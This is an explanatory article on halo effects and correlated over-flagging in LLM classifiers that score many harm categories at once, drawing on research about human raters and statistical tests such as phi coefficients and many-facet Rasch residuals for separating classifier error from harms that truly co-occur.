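# Halo effects and correlated over-flagging in LLM classifiers that score many harm categories at once

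## What does it mean for a classifier's harm flags to move together?

A multi-label harm classifier reads a text and decides, for each category of harm on a fixed list, whether the text contains it. Social media platforms run these classifiers on posts, and AI companies run them on what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Many newer classifiers are large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. Because each category gets its own decision, one text can receive several flags or none.

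A halo effect occurs in a classifier that scores many harm categories at once when its general impression of a text, such as "this is nasty", affects its decisions on specific categories. For example, it might correctly flag a rude post for harassment but also wrongly flag it for hate and violence. The term comes from psychology, where it describes people who rate someone on several traits at once and let one impression affect all the ratings. In a classifier, the visible symptom is correlated over-flagging, meaning that false flags in different categories fall on the same texts more often than chance predicts. This symptom is hard to identify because real harms also occur together. A threat against a religious group is both hateful and violent, so a classifier is right to flag it for both.

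### One post, six categories

A classifier scores an invented post for six categories of harm. The post reads, "Our landlord is a lying rat. Tell him so every time he shows his face." Trained reviewers would probably mark only harassment, and their decisions serve as the gold labels, the reference against which developers check a classifier. Suppose the developer has set a threshold of 0.5, above which a score becomes a flag, and the classifier returns these scores.

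| Category | Gold label | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | yes | 0.93 | yes |
| Hate | no | 0.61 | yes |
| Violence | no | 0.55 | yes |
| Self-harm | no | 0.08 | no |
| Sexual content | no | 0.03 | no |
| Illicit advice | no | 0.12 | no |

The hate and violence flags are false positives, but they do not establish a halo effect on their own. "Rat" may have triggered the hate flag, because hate speech often compares people to animals, and the faint menace in "every time he shows his face" could account for the violence score. Those would be two separate errors in the same post. A halo effect is a pattern across many posts, and testing for it requires a large set of texts with gold labels for every category.

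Some measured over-flagging is probably due to gold labels that omit harms present in the text. Many older benchmarks record only the most prominent harm, so a classifier that correctly finds a second one is scored as making a false positive. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked ten annotators to mark all the categories, out of fifteen, that applied to a text, and kept those chosen by a majority. Their 15,063 texts received 24,034 positive labels, about 1.6 each, so a second flag is often correct. Full annotation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For a prompt asking how to trick someone into sending money online, the paper's reference answer is illegal activity alone, so a flag for fraud counts as a mistake.

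A category's base rate is the share of texts that belong to it according to the gold labels. Its false positive rate is the share of all other texts that the classifier flags anyway. When the base rate is low, even a modest false positive rate can make most flags false. Suppose 10 posts in 1,000 contain hate, and the classifier catches all 10 with a false positive rate of 5%. It also flags about 50 of the remaining 990, so about five of every six hate flags are false, even though the classifier labels about 95% of the posts correctly.

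Low base rates can also hide misses. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the accuracy figures that large platforms publish about their automated moderation. YouTube reported that its system for user content was right 98.9% of the time and caught 0.15% of violations (its recall). If both numbers describe the same posts, roughly one post in a hundred broke the rules and the system missed nearly all of those violations.

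### What the classifier returns

A model can output the same six decisions in several formats. The format matters for halo effects because it determines whether the model makes the decisions together or separately.

OpenAI's moderation model returns one overall flag, plus a yes-or-no flag and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. The categories fall under six broad headings (harassment, hate, illicit, self-harm, sexual, violence), some with narrower entries such as harassment/threatening. This format is the most useful for studying halo effects because it shows when a score rises from 0.1 to 0.4, even if the category is never flagged. General-purpose LLMs can produce similar scores when prompted. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026), for instance, prompts its baseline models to score each class of harm.

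Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta, checks a conversation against many harm categories at once. Its prompt contains the full set of categories, fourteen in the example in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, followed by the conversation. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line, and adds a second line listing the violated categories only if it wrote "unsafe". This format makes the flags move together to some extent, because the model judges the whole text before any particular harm and flags no categories in a text it calls safe.

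Google's ShieldGemma checks one harm category per call. The prompt in the *ShieldGemma model card* contains a single guideline, such as the one against hate speech, and a question about whether the text violates it. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as the start of its answer. Checking all four of ShieldGemma's harm types takes four calls, and the six categories in the table above would take six.

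Joint scoring asks for all categories in one model call, and separate scoring uses one call per category. One model can do both. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, trained a single LLM on some datasets that ask a yes-or-no question about one category and others that ask for a comma-separated list of all that apply. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer chooses between joint and separate scoring. The model takes a written policy and a text, and judges the text by the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that traditional classifiers instead have to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplies six ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, on subjects including graphic violence and age-restricted goods, and a developer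 can put all six in one prompt or run them one at a time.

Some harm-classifier developers expect accuracy to fall when one call covers several policies. In *Checking multiple policy rules*, a thread on ShieldGemma's download page, a user, AmenRa, asked whether the model could check several rules in one pass. The developers replied that they had trained and evaluated it on one policy per call and did not expect it to do well with more. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) allows several policies in one prompt but warns of "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy" as their number grows. Lost accuracy could mean missed harms, scattered false flags or false flags that occur together, and neither source distinguishes among these.

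### Too many flags, flags together, harms together

Over-flagging means flagging a category more often than it appears in the gold labels, and it can occur in a single category. Correlated over-flagging means that false flags for two or more categories tend to fall on the same texts. True correlation is the tendency of the harms themselves to occur in the same texts, regardless of the classifier. The three are easy to confuse because each can produce many posts with several flags.

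Each row of the next table describes an invented test on 100 posts. In every row, the gold labels mark 20 posts as harassment and 20 as violence. If the two harms were independent, we would expect a fifth of the 20 harassment posts to also contain violence, so 4 posts would have both.

| Classifier and posts | Posts with both harms | Flags per category | Posts with both flags | False flags per category | Posts with two false flags |
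|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-flagging only | 4 | 40 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| False flags together only | 4 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| True correlation only | 16 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Over-flagging, with false flags together | 4 | 40 | 24 | 20 | 20 |

The classifier that only over-flags catches every real case but also flags a quarter of the 80 posts that lack each harm, so it raises twice as many flags as it should. Its false flags for the two harms overlap only as often as chance predicts. Of the 64 posts with neither harm, it wrongly flags 16 for each harm, including 4 for both.

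In the second row, the classifier misses 8 real cases of each harm and wrongly flags 8 harmless posts. Each category therefore still gets 20 flags, the same as its gold count, so comparing the totals would not reveal the errors. Yet the false flags for both harms fall on the same 8 posts, while chance would predict one post with both. The term "over-flagging" fits this case only loosely, since no category has too many flags overall.

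With true correlation only, harassment and violence occur together in 16 posts and the classifier makes no mistakes, so its flags are strongly correlated and all correct. The classifier that merely over-flags also raises both flags on 16 posts, so a count of double flags can't distinguish the two classifiers without a check against the gold labels.

The last row shows what a halo would typically produce, and ordinary accuracy figures cannot detect it. In each category, this classifier performs the same as the one in the first row. It finds every real case, it has a false positive rate of 25%, and half its flags are false. Developers usually publish per-category figures like these. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one number per category for how well the scores separate true cases from the rest (the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1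 is perfect), ranging from 0.637 for harassment/threatening to 0.950 for sexual content. A developer can use these numbers to judge which flags to trust, but not to tell whether the errors in two categories fall on the same posts.

A stricter measure counts a text as correct only if every category matches the gold labels. OpenAI has used it to test gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies at once. Oddly, the classifier with the halo would score higher on this measure than the one that scatters its errors. It gets 80 posts entirely right, against 64, because its mistakes are concentrated in fewer posts.

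Some true correlation between flags comes from overlapping category definitions. OpenAI defines harassment/threatening as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so any text correctly flagged for it should also be flagged for harassment. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* uses a prompt that defines violence to include depictions of self-harm. The same pair of flags can therefore be right under one set of definitions and wrong under another, so a fair test needs gold labels from people who used the same definitions as the classifier. Even with those labels, separating halo from true correlation requires statistical analysis.

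### Who relies on separate flags

Separate flags are useful when different harms need different responses. A platform that only wanted to block bad posts would need just a single yes or no. OpenAI suggests using the category results for routing and for human-review queues. For example, a platform might send self-harm posts to staff who can offer help and threats to staff who can call the police. If the flags are not distinct, each team will also get posts meant for the other.

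In the European Union, the category also has legal weight. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, as reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform that restricts a post to give the user a statement of reasons that refers to the legal or contractual ground for the decision. Eight large social media platforms filed 630 million of these statements for the second half of 2025, and Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok processed 91% of its own by fully automated means. If a platform takes the ground from a classifier's flag, a user whose post was only rude but was flagged as hate is given a false reason and has to contest it.

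These errors also carry over into public statistics. Platforms now report under common categories, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents this as a way to compare the volume of moderation across platforms in areas such as cyber violence or scams. If one platform's classifier adds a violence flag to most harassing posts and another's does not, the first platform will appear to have more violent content, even if users post similar content on both.

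Developers who test AI models for safety also report results by category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model did better than its predecessor in all six categories of a test for users under 18, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and activities. How much these gains show about six separate behaviours depends on how distinct the scores are. If an LLM judge (a language model that grades texts or other models' answers) formed one general impression of each answer and based all the scores partly on it, the six gains might be little more than one gain counted six times. Improvement in the other categories could also hide a real decline in one.

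Researchers often use flags as data. Kou and colleagues calculate from human labels how often each pair of categories occurs together, and build that table into their detector to improve its predictions. If a team saved money by calculating the table from the flags of a classifier with a halo effect, it would build the halo effect into the new detector, and might well publish it as a finding about which harms occur together. Researchers could not detect this mistake with most existing datasets. Edman and colleagues gathered 36 English hate-speech datasets and list only two as multi-label. Most of the others label each post with a yes-or-no decision or one category from several, so researchers cannot use them to check whether a second flag on the same post was correct.

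## What did research on human raters find about halo?

Psychologists have studied halo in human raters since the early twentieth century. The raters scored army cadets, teachers, employees and essays, so none of this evidence concerns harm classifiers. It is still relevant because experimenters tested rival explanations of why one rater's scores are correlated and tried several remedies.

### Thorndike's cadets

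The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He examined army officers' ratings of the men under them for physique, intelligence, leadership and character, including loyalty and dependability. He then calculated the correlation between the scores for different traits, which is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly.

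An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, reproduces some of his figures. One officer rated 137 aviation cadets, and his ratings for intelligence correlated at .58 with those for leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. Eight raters also scored cadets for general ability as an officer and for flying ability, and the two scores correlated at .67 on average.

Thorndike thought correlations like these "too high and too even". They were too high because a cadet's build is a poor guide to his intelligence, and flying is a specialised skill that many good officers would lack. They were too even because real links between traits should differ in strength. Intelligence probably helps a man lead, yet in the officer's scores it correlated almost as strongly with physique as with leadership. Thorndike also objected to three other raters' correlations between physique and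 the other traits, though these were lower, averaging between .28 and .39. He concluded that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities" (quoted in CiteOriginal's *Quoted Definition*).

The argument depends on an accurate estimate of how strongly these traits are actually correlated. If strong cadets really were more intelligent, some of the .51 correlation reflected a real relationship between the traits.

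### True and illusory halo

William Cooper's review *Ubiquitous Halo* (1981) addressed this problem by splitting the observed correlation into two parts. True halo, despite its name, is not a rater error but the real correlation between traits, such as wide vocabulary and good grammar in essays. Illusory halo is the correlation that the rater adds.

Random error complicates the split. Raters get distracted or see too little of the person, and the resulting slips pull correlations down. Suppose that two traits truly correlate at .50, and that a rater's score for each trait is its true value plus two errors: a general impression, which shifts both scores by the same amount, and a random slip, which differs between them. If the true values have a variance of 1, the impression a variance of *v* and the slips a variance of *e*, all independent of one another, the two scores will correlate at

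(0.50 + *v*) / (1 + *v* + *e*)

With *v* at 0.25 and no slips, the scores correlate at .60, so halo has added .10 to the traits' correlation of .50. Adding slips with a variance of 0.75 lowers the scores' correlation to about .38, which is less than the traits' correlation, although the halo is as large as before.

Several studies reported this pattern, which researchers called negative halo. Lance, Fisicaro and LaPointe (1990) reanalysed data from two of these studies and concluded that ordinary halo combined with inaccurate rating could produce it. They suggested that halo might be more widespread than other researchers had come to think.

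Correlations between ratings can also be a poor guide to the true correlations between the qualities being rated. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds (1988) asked people to rate sets of videotapes that differed in how strongly those qualities were correlated. The ratings reflected these differences only weakly. Only extreme differences in true correlation produced reliable differences in the ratings, and raters overestimated correlations only where the true ones were small.

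### Three explanations

Fisicaro and Lance proposed three causal models of halo in 1990. In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect*, Kim (2020) explains them in terms of people who score essays on criteria such as content, organisation, vocabulary and language use.

In the general impression model, the rater forms an overall judgment of the essay and pulls every score towards it. Scores should then be correlated across all the criteria, even those that have little in common. Asking for an overall score alongside the specific ones should strengthen the effect, because it prompts the rater to form an overall judgment.

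In the salient dimension model, a rater's score on one conspicuous criterion influences their scores on the rest. Kim gives the example of a scoring guide that awards 30 of its 100 points for content and only 5 for mechanics, which makes content look important. The other scores should follow the score for content, and drawing attention to a different criterion should change which score they follow. Layout might also make a criterion conspicuous. In an eye-tracking study by Winke and Lim (2015), raters looked longest at whichever criterion was on the left of the scoring sheet.

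In the inadequate discrimination model, the rater cannot tell the criteria apart, perhaps because their definitions are vague. A rater who confuses varied vocabulary with complex grammar will give similar scores for vocabulary and language use. If this model is right, excess correlation should appear mainly between criteria that are easy to confuse, and clearer definitions should help.

In *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994) found that, of the three models, the general impression model best accounted for the halo in a set of ratings. They suspected that this result might depend on the rating conditions, so in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994) set up conditions that favoured each model in turn. Halo from a general impression appeared even under conditions designed to produce the other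 kinds. They concluded that halo is a single phenomenon and proposed defining it as the influence of a general impression on specific ratings.

Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, later tested whether halo error grows with the true correlation between traits. They found no relationship, either for individual raters or for groups. If confusion between traits were the main cause of halo error, one would expect it to grow, since traits that really go together are probably easier to confuse. There is no such reason to expect a general impression to produce more halo error between related traits.

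Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found that the strength of a rater's halo varied from one occasion to another. They measured its consistency on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent. Consistency averaged .20 when raters saw the same people behaving differently, and .18 when both the people and their behaviour changed. It was moderate only when raters saw the same people in the same recorded performances. A rater's halo on one batch therefore poorly predicts that rater's halo on the next, so nobody could measure it once and subtract it from all later ratings.

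### Is halo an error?

For most of the twentieth century, researchers took it for granted that halo made ratings worse. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, rejected that view and most of what went with it. The conventional account held that halo is common, that it is an error by the rater with true and illusory components, that it inflates correlations because a general evaluation influences specific judgments, and that it does harm. After reviewing the research, they judged each of these claims wrong or problematic. They also asked applied researchers to stop using halo indices as outcome measures. (A typical index is the average correlation between a rater's scores on different traits.)

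Research had already cast doubt on the claim that halo makes ratings less accurate. Murphy and Balzer pooled earlier studies in 1989 and, as Kim reports, found only a weak association between measures of halo and measures of accuracy. Cooper had called this the "halo-accuracy paradox". In *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-Based Performance Evaluations*, Tallarigo varied how long raters waited before scoring and similarly found that standard measures of rater error did not always measure inaccuracy. Tallarigo advised researchers to take the true correlations into account as well.

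Random error explains part of the paradox. In the formula above, a careless rater has a lower correlation between scores than a careful one with the same halo. Someone who filled in the form at random would have a correlation near zero, so the index would show almost no halo even though the ratings were useless.

A general impression can also be informative. Suppose a supervisor has to rate how well an employee handles angry customers but has never seen it. If employees who do well at most things usually do this well too, a guess based on the overall impression will be right more often than a blind one. Guessing this way raises the correlation between the supervisor's scores and makes them more accurate on average, though it will be wrong about an otherwise good employee who loses his temper with customers.

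Whether that trade is acceptable depends on what the ratings are for. Murphy and colleagues pointed out that halo may be harmless, and may even make scores more reliable, when the aim is to rank people from best to worst overall. It is harmful when the aim is diagnosis. Kim notes that second-language writers often acquire different skills at different rates, so a student who gets the same score on every criterion can't tell which ones to practise. A moderation team that sends hate and self-harm content to different staff needs this diagnostic accuracy.

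The 1994 and 1997 experiments addressed the question of cause, finding that general impressions do influence specific ratings. Murphy and colleagues had also concluded that true and illusory halo can't be separated in most field settings. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, argue that this no longer holds in general, because a statistical model by Jin and Chiu can identify individual raters with halo. The model assumes that normal raters treat some criteria as harder to satisfy than others, while a halo rater scores them all as if they were equally hard.

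Eckes and Jin applied the model to trained specialists who marked essays in a German exam for university applicants. Among 18 raters who scored three criteria, it identified none as showing halo with any confidence. Among 12 who scored nine criteria, it identified three. Allowing for halo changed the second group's ranking of examinees by less than one place on average. This is reassuring about the exam, but each of those 12 raters had scored only about 30 essays, and the model fitted the data no better than a simpler one without halo. The model can also detect only a narrow kind of halo. If a rater let a good impression raise every score for an essay but still marked grammar more harshly than structure across the whole batch, the model would probably class that rater as normal.

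On balance, Murphy and colleagues were right about the indices, because a high correlation between scores isn't enough to establish halo, or a low one to establish good rating. Their review does not refute the experimental evidence that general impressions influence specific scores.

### Rating one trait at a time

If a general impression causes halo, scoring everybody on one trait before starting the next may help, because the rater has less chance to carry an impression across. *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, a university textbook chapter, recommends this to supervisors, who might rate everyone's attendance one day and dependability the next. The chapter includes no data, but two experiments are relevant to its advice.

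Kim asked four experienced teachers of English to score 33 essays on four criteria. They scored all the essays on one criterion, waited at least a week, and then scored them on another, with the essays in a new order. Eleven newly trained raters then scored 30 of the same essays. They also saw one criterion on the screen at a time and could not go back to change a score, but they gave all four scores for an essay in the same session. The table shows the correlations. For the new raters, it uses the scores they gave when the criteria were in the usual order.

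| Pair of criteria | Experts, at least a week between criteria | Novices, all criteria in one session |
|---|---|---|
| Content and organisation | .61 | .90 |
| Vocabulary and language use | .51 | .86 |
| Content and vocabulary | .37 | .60 |
| Organisation and language use | .35 | .67 |
| Content and language use | .29 | .64 |
| Organisation and vocabulary | .23 | .72 |

The essays were nearly the same, so differences in true correlation cannot explain much of the gap. The correlation between every pair of criteria is higher for the novices, and the largest difference is for organisation and vocabulary, which few people would confuse. This pattern fits a general impression of the essay better than an inability to tell similar criteria apart. The two groups differed in experience as well as procedure, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the week's wait. But the experiment suggests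 that hiding the other criteria is not enough to prevent halo when the rater goes straight from one score to the next with the same essay in view.

Kim was mainly interested in the order of the criteria, which made little difference. The novices' correlations averaged .76 in the usual order, .79 in reverse and .74 in random order. On another common index, the spread of each essay's scores across the criteria, the usual order did best and random order did worse. Random order did best on a third index, how clearly the criteria differed in difficulty. Because the results differ by index, they give only weak support for shuffling the criteria.

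Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, ran a closer comparison with paid workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Workers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one condition, each task covered one criterion, and the researchers released the tasks for different criteria on different days. In the other, each task covered all five criteria in shuffled order. More than 500 workers took part for each type of text.

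The researchers then measured how much one worker's scores for one text varied across the criteria. When workers scored everything at once, this variance fell from .538 to .338 for reviews and from .558 to .404 for profiles. The average score barely changed, so the workers had not become more generous or harsher. The drop in variance is consistent with an overall impression of the text influencing all of its scores.

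Some of the fall in variance across criteria may have other causes. Workers who scored all the criteria at once also used the extremes of the scale less, and their scores varied less from text to text. The drop in variance from text to text was smaller, at about 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles, compared with 37% and 28% for the variance across criteria. A worker's mood or standards may also change between days, which would add variance to the separate scores even if the worker distinguished the criteria no better. One of the five criteria was overall quality, and the general impression model implies that asking for it would increase halo in the joint task. The experiment is good evidence that joint rating brings scores closer together, but weaker evidence of how much of that effect is error.

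A more expensive version gives each trait to a different rater. Eckes and Jin report that Lai and colleagues (2015) found signs of less halo in essay scores this way than when one rater scored every trait. Although this stops a rater from carrying an impression from one score to the next, several raters can still form the same impression of an essay. If a confident opening impresses all of them, their scores for separate traits will still rise together. Marais and Andrich called this a common rater halo effect.

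### Training and sharper definitions

Training is the usual remedy in exam marking. Kim says specialists in writing assessment widely agree that it reduces biases in new raters, though Weigle (1994) found that it changed experienced raters less. Those biases include severity, so the agreement is not specific evidence about halo. Kim's novices were trained in person and online, with examples for each criterion and practice essays they could score and compare with the experts' scores. Their correlations still averaged at least .74. There was no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether training had lowered them.

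The early textbook that reproduced Thorndike's figures argued that the average rater would need a well-designed scale to overcome the bias. One later design attaches a description of typical behaviour to each point on the scale, so that a 5 for preparation, for example, has a definite meaning. *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) tested such scales on 30 graduate students, who rated three professors they had all studied under. Some scales had the descriptions, some covered the same traits without them, and some used traits that the researchers had chosen in advance.

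One measure, which the study called composite halo error, showed halo with all three designs, while two other measures showed none with any of them. Three professors are far too few for a firm conclusion. Still, one would expect this result if halo comes mainly from a general impression, because a clearer definition of preparation does not change what a student thinks of the professor.

### Subtracting the overall impression

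The remaining remedy is to correct the scores after the raters have given them. In 1980, Landy, Vance, Barnes-Farrell and Steele proposed collecting an overall rating along with the specific ones, subtracting from each specific score the part that the overall rating predicts, and using what is left.

Henik and Tzelgov (1985), in *Control of Halo Error*, objected that this may remove true variance too. An overall rating reflects real merit as well as the rater's bias, and the subtraction takes out both. An extreme case makes the problem plain. Imagine a perfect rater, with no halo and no random error, who scores people on four traits that truly correlate at .50 with one another. The rater's overall rating is simply the sum of the four scores, so it correlates at about .79 with each trait. The standard formula for the correlation between two scores once a third has been held constant is

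(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₉*r*₂₉) / √((1 − *r*₁₉²)(1 − *r*₂₉²))

where 1 and 2 stand for the two traits and 9 for the overall rating. Here it gives (.50 − .625) / (1 − .625), or about −.33. The correction has taken faultless ratings of traits that go together and made the traits look as if they exclude each other.

Henik and Tzelgov suggested using multiple regression instead, with halo treated as a suppressor variable, which improves a prediction by accounting for the irrelevant part of another measure. To predict later job performance, for example, a researcher can include both the specific rating and the overall one in the regression, which estimates how much of the overall rating to discount. This method requires an outside measure to predict, which serves the same purpose as gold labels for a classifier.

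Ito and Kashima tried a more recent correction on their crowd ratings. Their statistical model estimates each worker's impression of each text as a separate quantity, which depends on the text's real quality and on how generous that worker usually is. It also assumes that a worker's scores for a text are equally variable on every criterion. They treated the average of 100 ratings, collected one criterion at a time, as the truth. They then compared how well this model and a simpler one with no impression term recovered the true ranking of the texts from the joint scores of five to ten workers.

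The correction worked best for overall quality. With ten workers, the correlation with the true ranking rose from .31 to .60 for reviews and from .74 to .82 for profiles. Results on the specific criteria were inconsistent. With ten workers, all of them improved for reviews, and coherence rose from .08 to .52. For profiles, organisation improved from .55 to .75, but coherence fell from .69 to .64 and the correlation for the workers' ratings on the "overall" criterion fell from .58 to .38. Ito and Kashima think the model may fail on specific criteria because it ignores how the criteria relate to one another.

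## How can halo be told apart from harms that really occur together?

The dispute about human raters depended on the true correlation between the traits, which researchers could rarely observe. Developers of harm classifiers can use gold labels to estimate how often the harms really occur together, and then estimate how much correlation the classifier has added. The available statistics range from a simple correlation between flags, which is weak evidence of halo, to the residuals of a model of the whole rating process. Most come from general statistics and educational testing, and researchers have seldom applied them to harm classifiers, so the main example here is invented.

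A classifier checks 1,000 posts for harassment and violence. It catches every real case of both harms but also raises false flags.

| Gold labels | Posts | Harassment flags | Violence flags | Posts with both flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 800 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Harassment only | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Violence only | 60 | 24 | 60 | 24 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 224 | 200 | 144 |

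### Correlation between flags

The phi coefficient measures how strongly two yes-or-no decisions go together. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ones and zeros. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of posts with each flag and *p*₁₂ is the share with both,

φ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The numerator is the covariance, which is the observed overlap minus the overlap expected if the flags were independent. In the example, 14.4% of posts have both flags, compared with about 4.5% expected under independence, which gives a phi of .59. On its own, this phi is nearly useless as evidence of halo because it also reflects the true correlation between the harms.

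The gold labels mark 140 posts as harassment, 100 as violence and 40 as both, which gives a phi of .25. The phi between the classifier's flags is .34 higher, but that difference can't simply be attributed to halo, because ordinary errors also change the correlation. Suppose each flag depended only on its own gold label, with errors that were otherwise random. The phi between the flags would then equal the gold phi multiplied by the harassment flag's correlation with its gold label and by the violence flag's correlation with its gold label. Neither correlation can exceed 1, so random errors can only move the flags' phi towards zero. For example, a classifier that caught every case and, for each category, falsely flagged a random 7.5% of the other posts would have correlations of about .80 and .74 with the gold labels, and the phi between its flags would be only .15.

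A phi for the flags well above the gold phi is therefore a warning sign of halo, because independent errors can't produce it. Halo may still be present when the flags' phi is at or below the gold phi, since random errors can mask it, as they can in human ratings.

### Errors on posts with the same gold labels

A better test compares posts whose gold labels are identical. Among the 800 posts with neither harm, every flag is false, and differences in the gold labels cannot explain any correlation between the flags for the two harms. The classifier falsely flags 60 of these posts for each harm. If these errors were independent, about 4.5 posts would have both (60 × 60 / 800), but 40 do, and phi is .64.

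Chance does not plausibly explain the overlap. Shuffling the violence flags among the 800 posts many times would give an average overlap of 4.5, with a standard deviation of about 2. This calculation assumes that the posts are separate cases. If 30 of the 40 were copies of one spam message, the test would provide far less evidence than it appears to.

Holding the gold labels fixed is motivated by research on multi-label data in general. *Estimating Conditional Covariance between labels for Multilabel Data* (Park and Read, 2025) points out that all labels will be correlated to some degree because they depend on the same input. The important question is whether they are still correlated after accounting for that input. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, its outputs don't vary once the text is fixed, so there is no correlation to measure. Grouping texts by their gold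 labels is a workable compromise because the texts within a group still differ.

Those remaining differences can produce correlated errors without any halo. Suppose half of the clean posts come from a gaming forum, where trash talk causes 14% of posts to be falsely flagged for each harm, and half come from a gardening forum, where the rate is 1%. Even if the errors were independent within each forum, phi across all 800 posts would be about .06. That is much too small to explain a phi of .64, but a developer who found a phi of .06 should check for such mixtures before attributing the correlation to a general impression.

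Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured correlated errors of this size in a real LLM judge, though on science answers rather than harmful text. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether each of ten checklist points appeared in a short answer, and Zhu knew the correct decisions because the answers had been built from those points. The average correlation between errors on different points was .063. The number of errors per answer had a variance of .72. The expected variance was .47 if errors were independent, and .59 after allowing for some checklist points being harder than others. These differences in difficulty account for roughly half of the excess. The rest could come from a general impression, from answers that are hard to mark, or from both.

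Different fields can interpret correlated errors in opposite ways. *Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes* (2015) describes a method that trains a separate yes-or-no model for each label and then measures the dependence among the models' errors. Researchers use this method to learn about the data. When the models make errors on the same texts, researchers infer that the labels are related in some way the models have missed. In a study of halo, the same correlation would count against the classifier. But a song lyric about a fight might mislead a harassment model and a violence model that share no components, so error correlation shows that false flags occur together without identifying the cause.

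It is also hard to tell whether errors are more strongly correlated on some texts than on others. Park and Read compared three statistical models on simulated labels. All three could detect that labels were correlated given the input, but when the covariance was the same for every input, all three wrongly indicated that it varied. A model of this kind is therefore not enough on its own to show that halo is stronger on, say, longer posts.

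### False violence flags on harassing posts

The general impression account predicts more specifically that the classifier will falsely flag violence more often on harassing posts than on clean ones, because real harassment gives it a bad impression of the post. In the example, the classifier flags violence on 40% of the 100 posts that contain only harassment, compared with 7.5% of clean posts.

Error correlation would miss this. The classifier catches all 100 cases of harassment, so there are no harassment errors in this group for the violence errors to correlate with. If it did miss some cases, an analyst would need to track the direction of each error. Suppose two posts are harassing but not violent. The classifier might give no flags to the milder post and both flags to the nastier one. It would then make one error on each post, a missed harassment flag on the first and a false violence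 flag on the second. Recording only whether each decision was right or wrong would make the two kinds of error look negatively correlated. Correlating the flags themselves within the group would show that they tend to occur together.

One weakness of this comparison is that harassing posts probably contain more borderline violent language than clean posts do. "He'll get what's coming to him" may fall just short of the definition of violence, and a classifier could get it wrong without forming any general impression of the post. If harassing posts also attract more false flags for distant categories, such as self-harm or sexual content, borderline wording is a less likely explanation. If the excess appears only for violence and hate, the classifier may be confusing neighbouring categories, as the inadequate discrimination model of human halo would predict.

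In the other direction, the classifier falsely flags harassment on 24 of the 60 posts that contain only violence, which is also 40%. If harassment had raised the violence flags but violence had not raised the harassment flags, that would suggest harassment was the salient dimension.

### Residuals from a many-facet Rasch model

All of these comparisons treat a post as either harmful or not, although posts with the same gold labels differ in how harmful they are. A many-facet Rasch model puts texts on a continuous scale instead. It also adjusts for raters who consistently flag too much or too little, which makes it useful when several people or models have scored the same texts.

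Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, provide the closest application to harm classification. Nine LLMs rated social media comments on ten items, including insult, dehumanisation, violence and genocide, mostly on five-point scales. The model gives the odds that a rater chooses rating *k* over the rating just below it:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hateful a comment must be to get a high rating on this item, α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of moving up to rating *k*. Severity can be confusing here because a "severe" rater gives hate speech low ratings and so flags less, just as a severe marker gives essays low marks.

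Yes-or-no flags have only one step, so τ can be folded into δ. For a text with θ = 1, a violence category with δ = 1.5 and a rater with α = 0.5, the log odds of a flag are −1, a probability of 27%. The residual is the observed decision minus the expected one, so it is 0.73 if the rater flags the text and −0.27 if not. To make residuals comparable between common and rare flags, each is divided by the standard deviation that the model predicts for that decision, which gives 1.65 and −0.61.

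An analyst can look for halo by correlating one rater's standardised residuals for each pair of categories across all the texts, then averaging the correlations. A rater biased against particular texts would flag several categories on them more often than expected, making the average positive. A rater that merely flagged too much overall would not produce this pattern, because the model's expected scores already account for severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used this average to measure halo in essay scoring and warned that the raw correlations between scores mostly reflected real links between writing skills.

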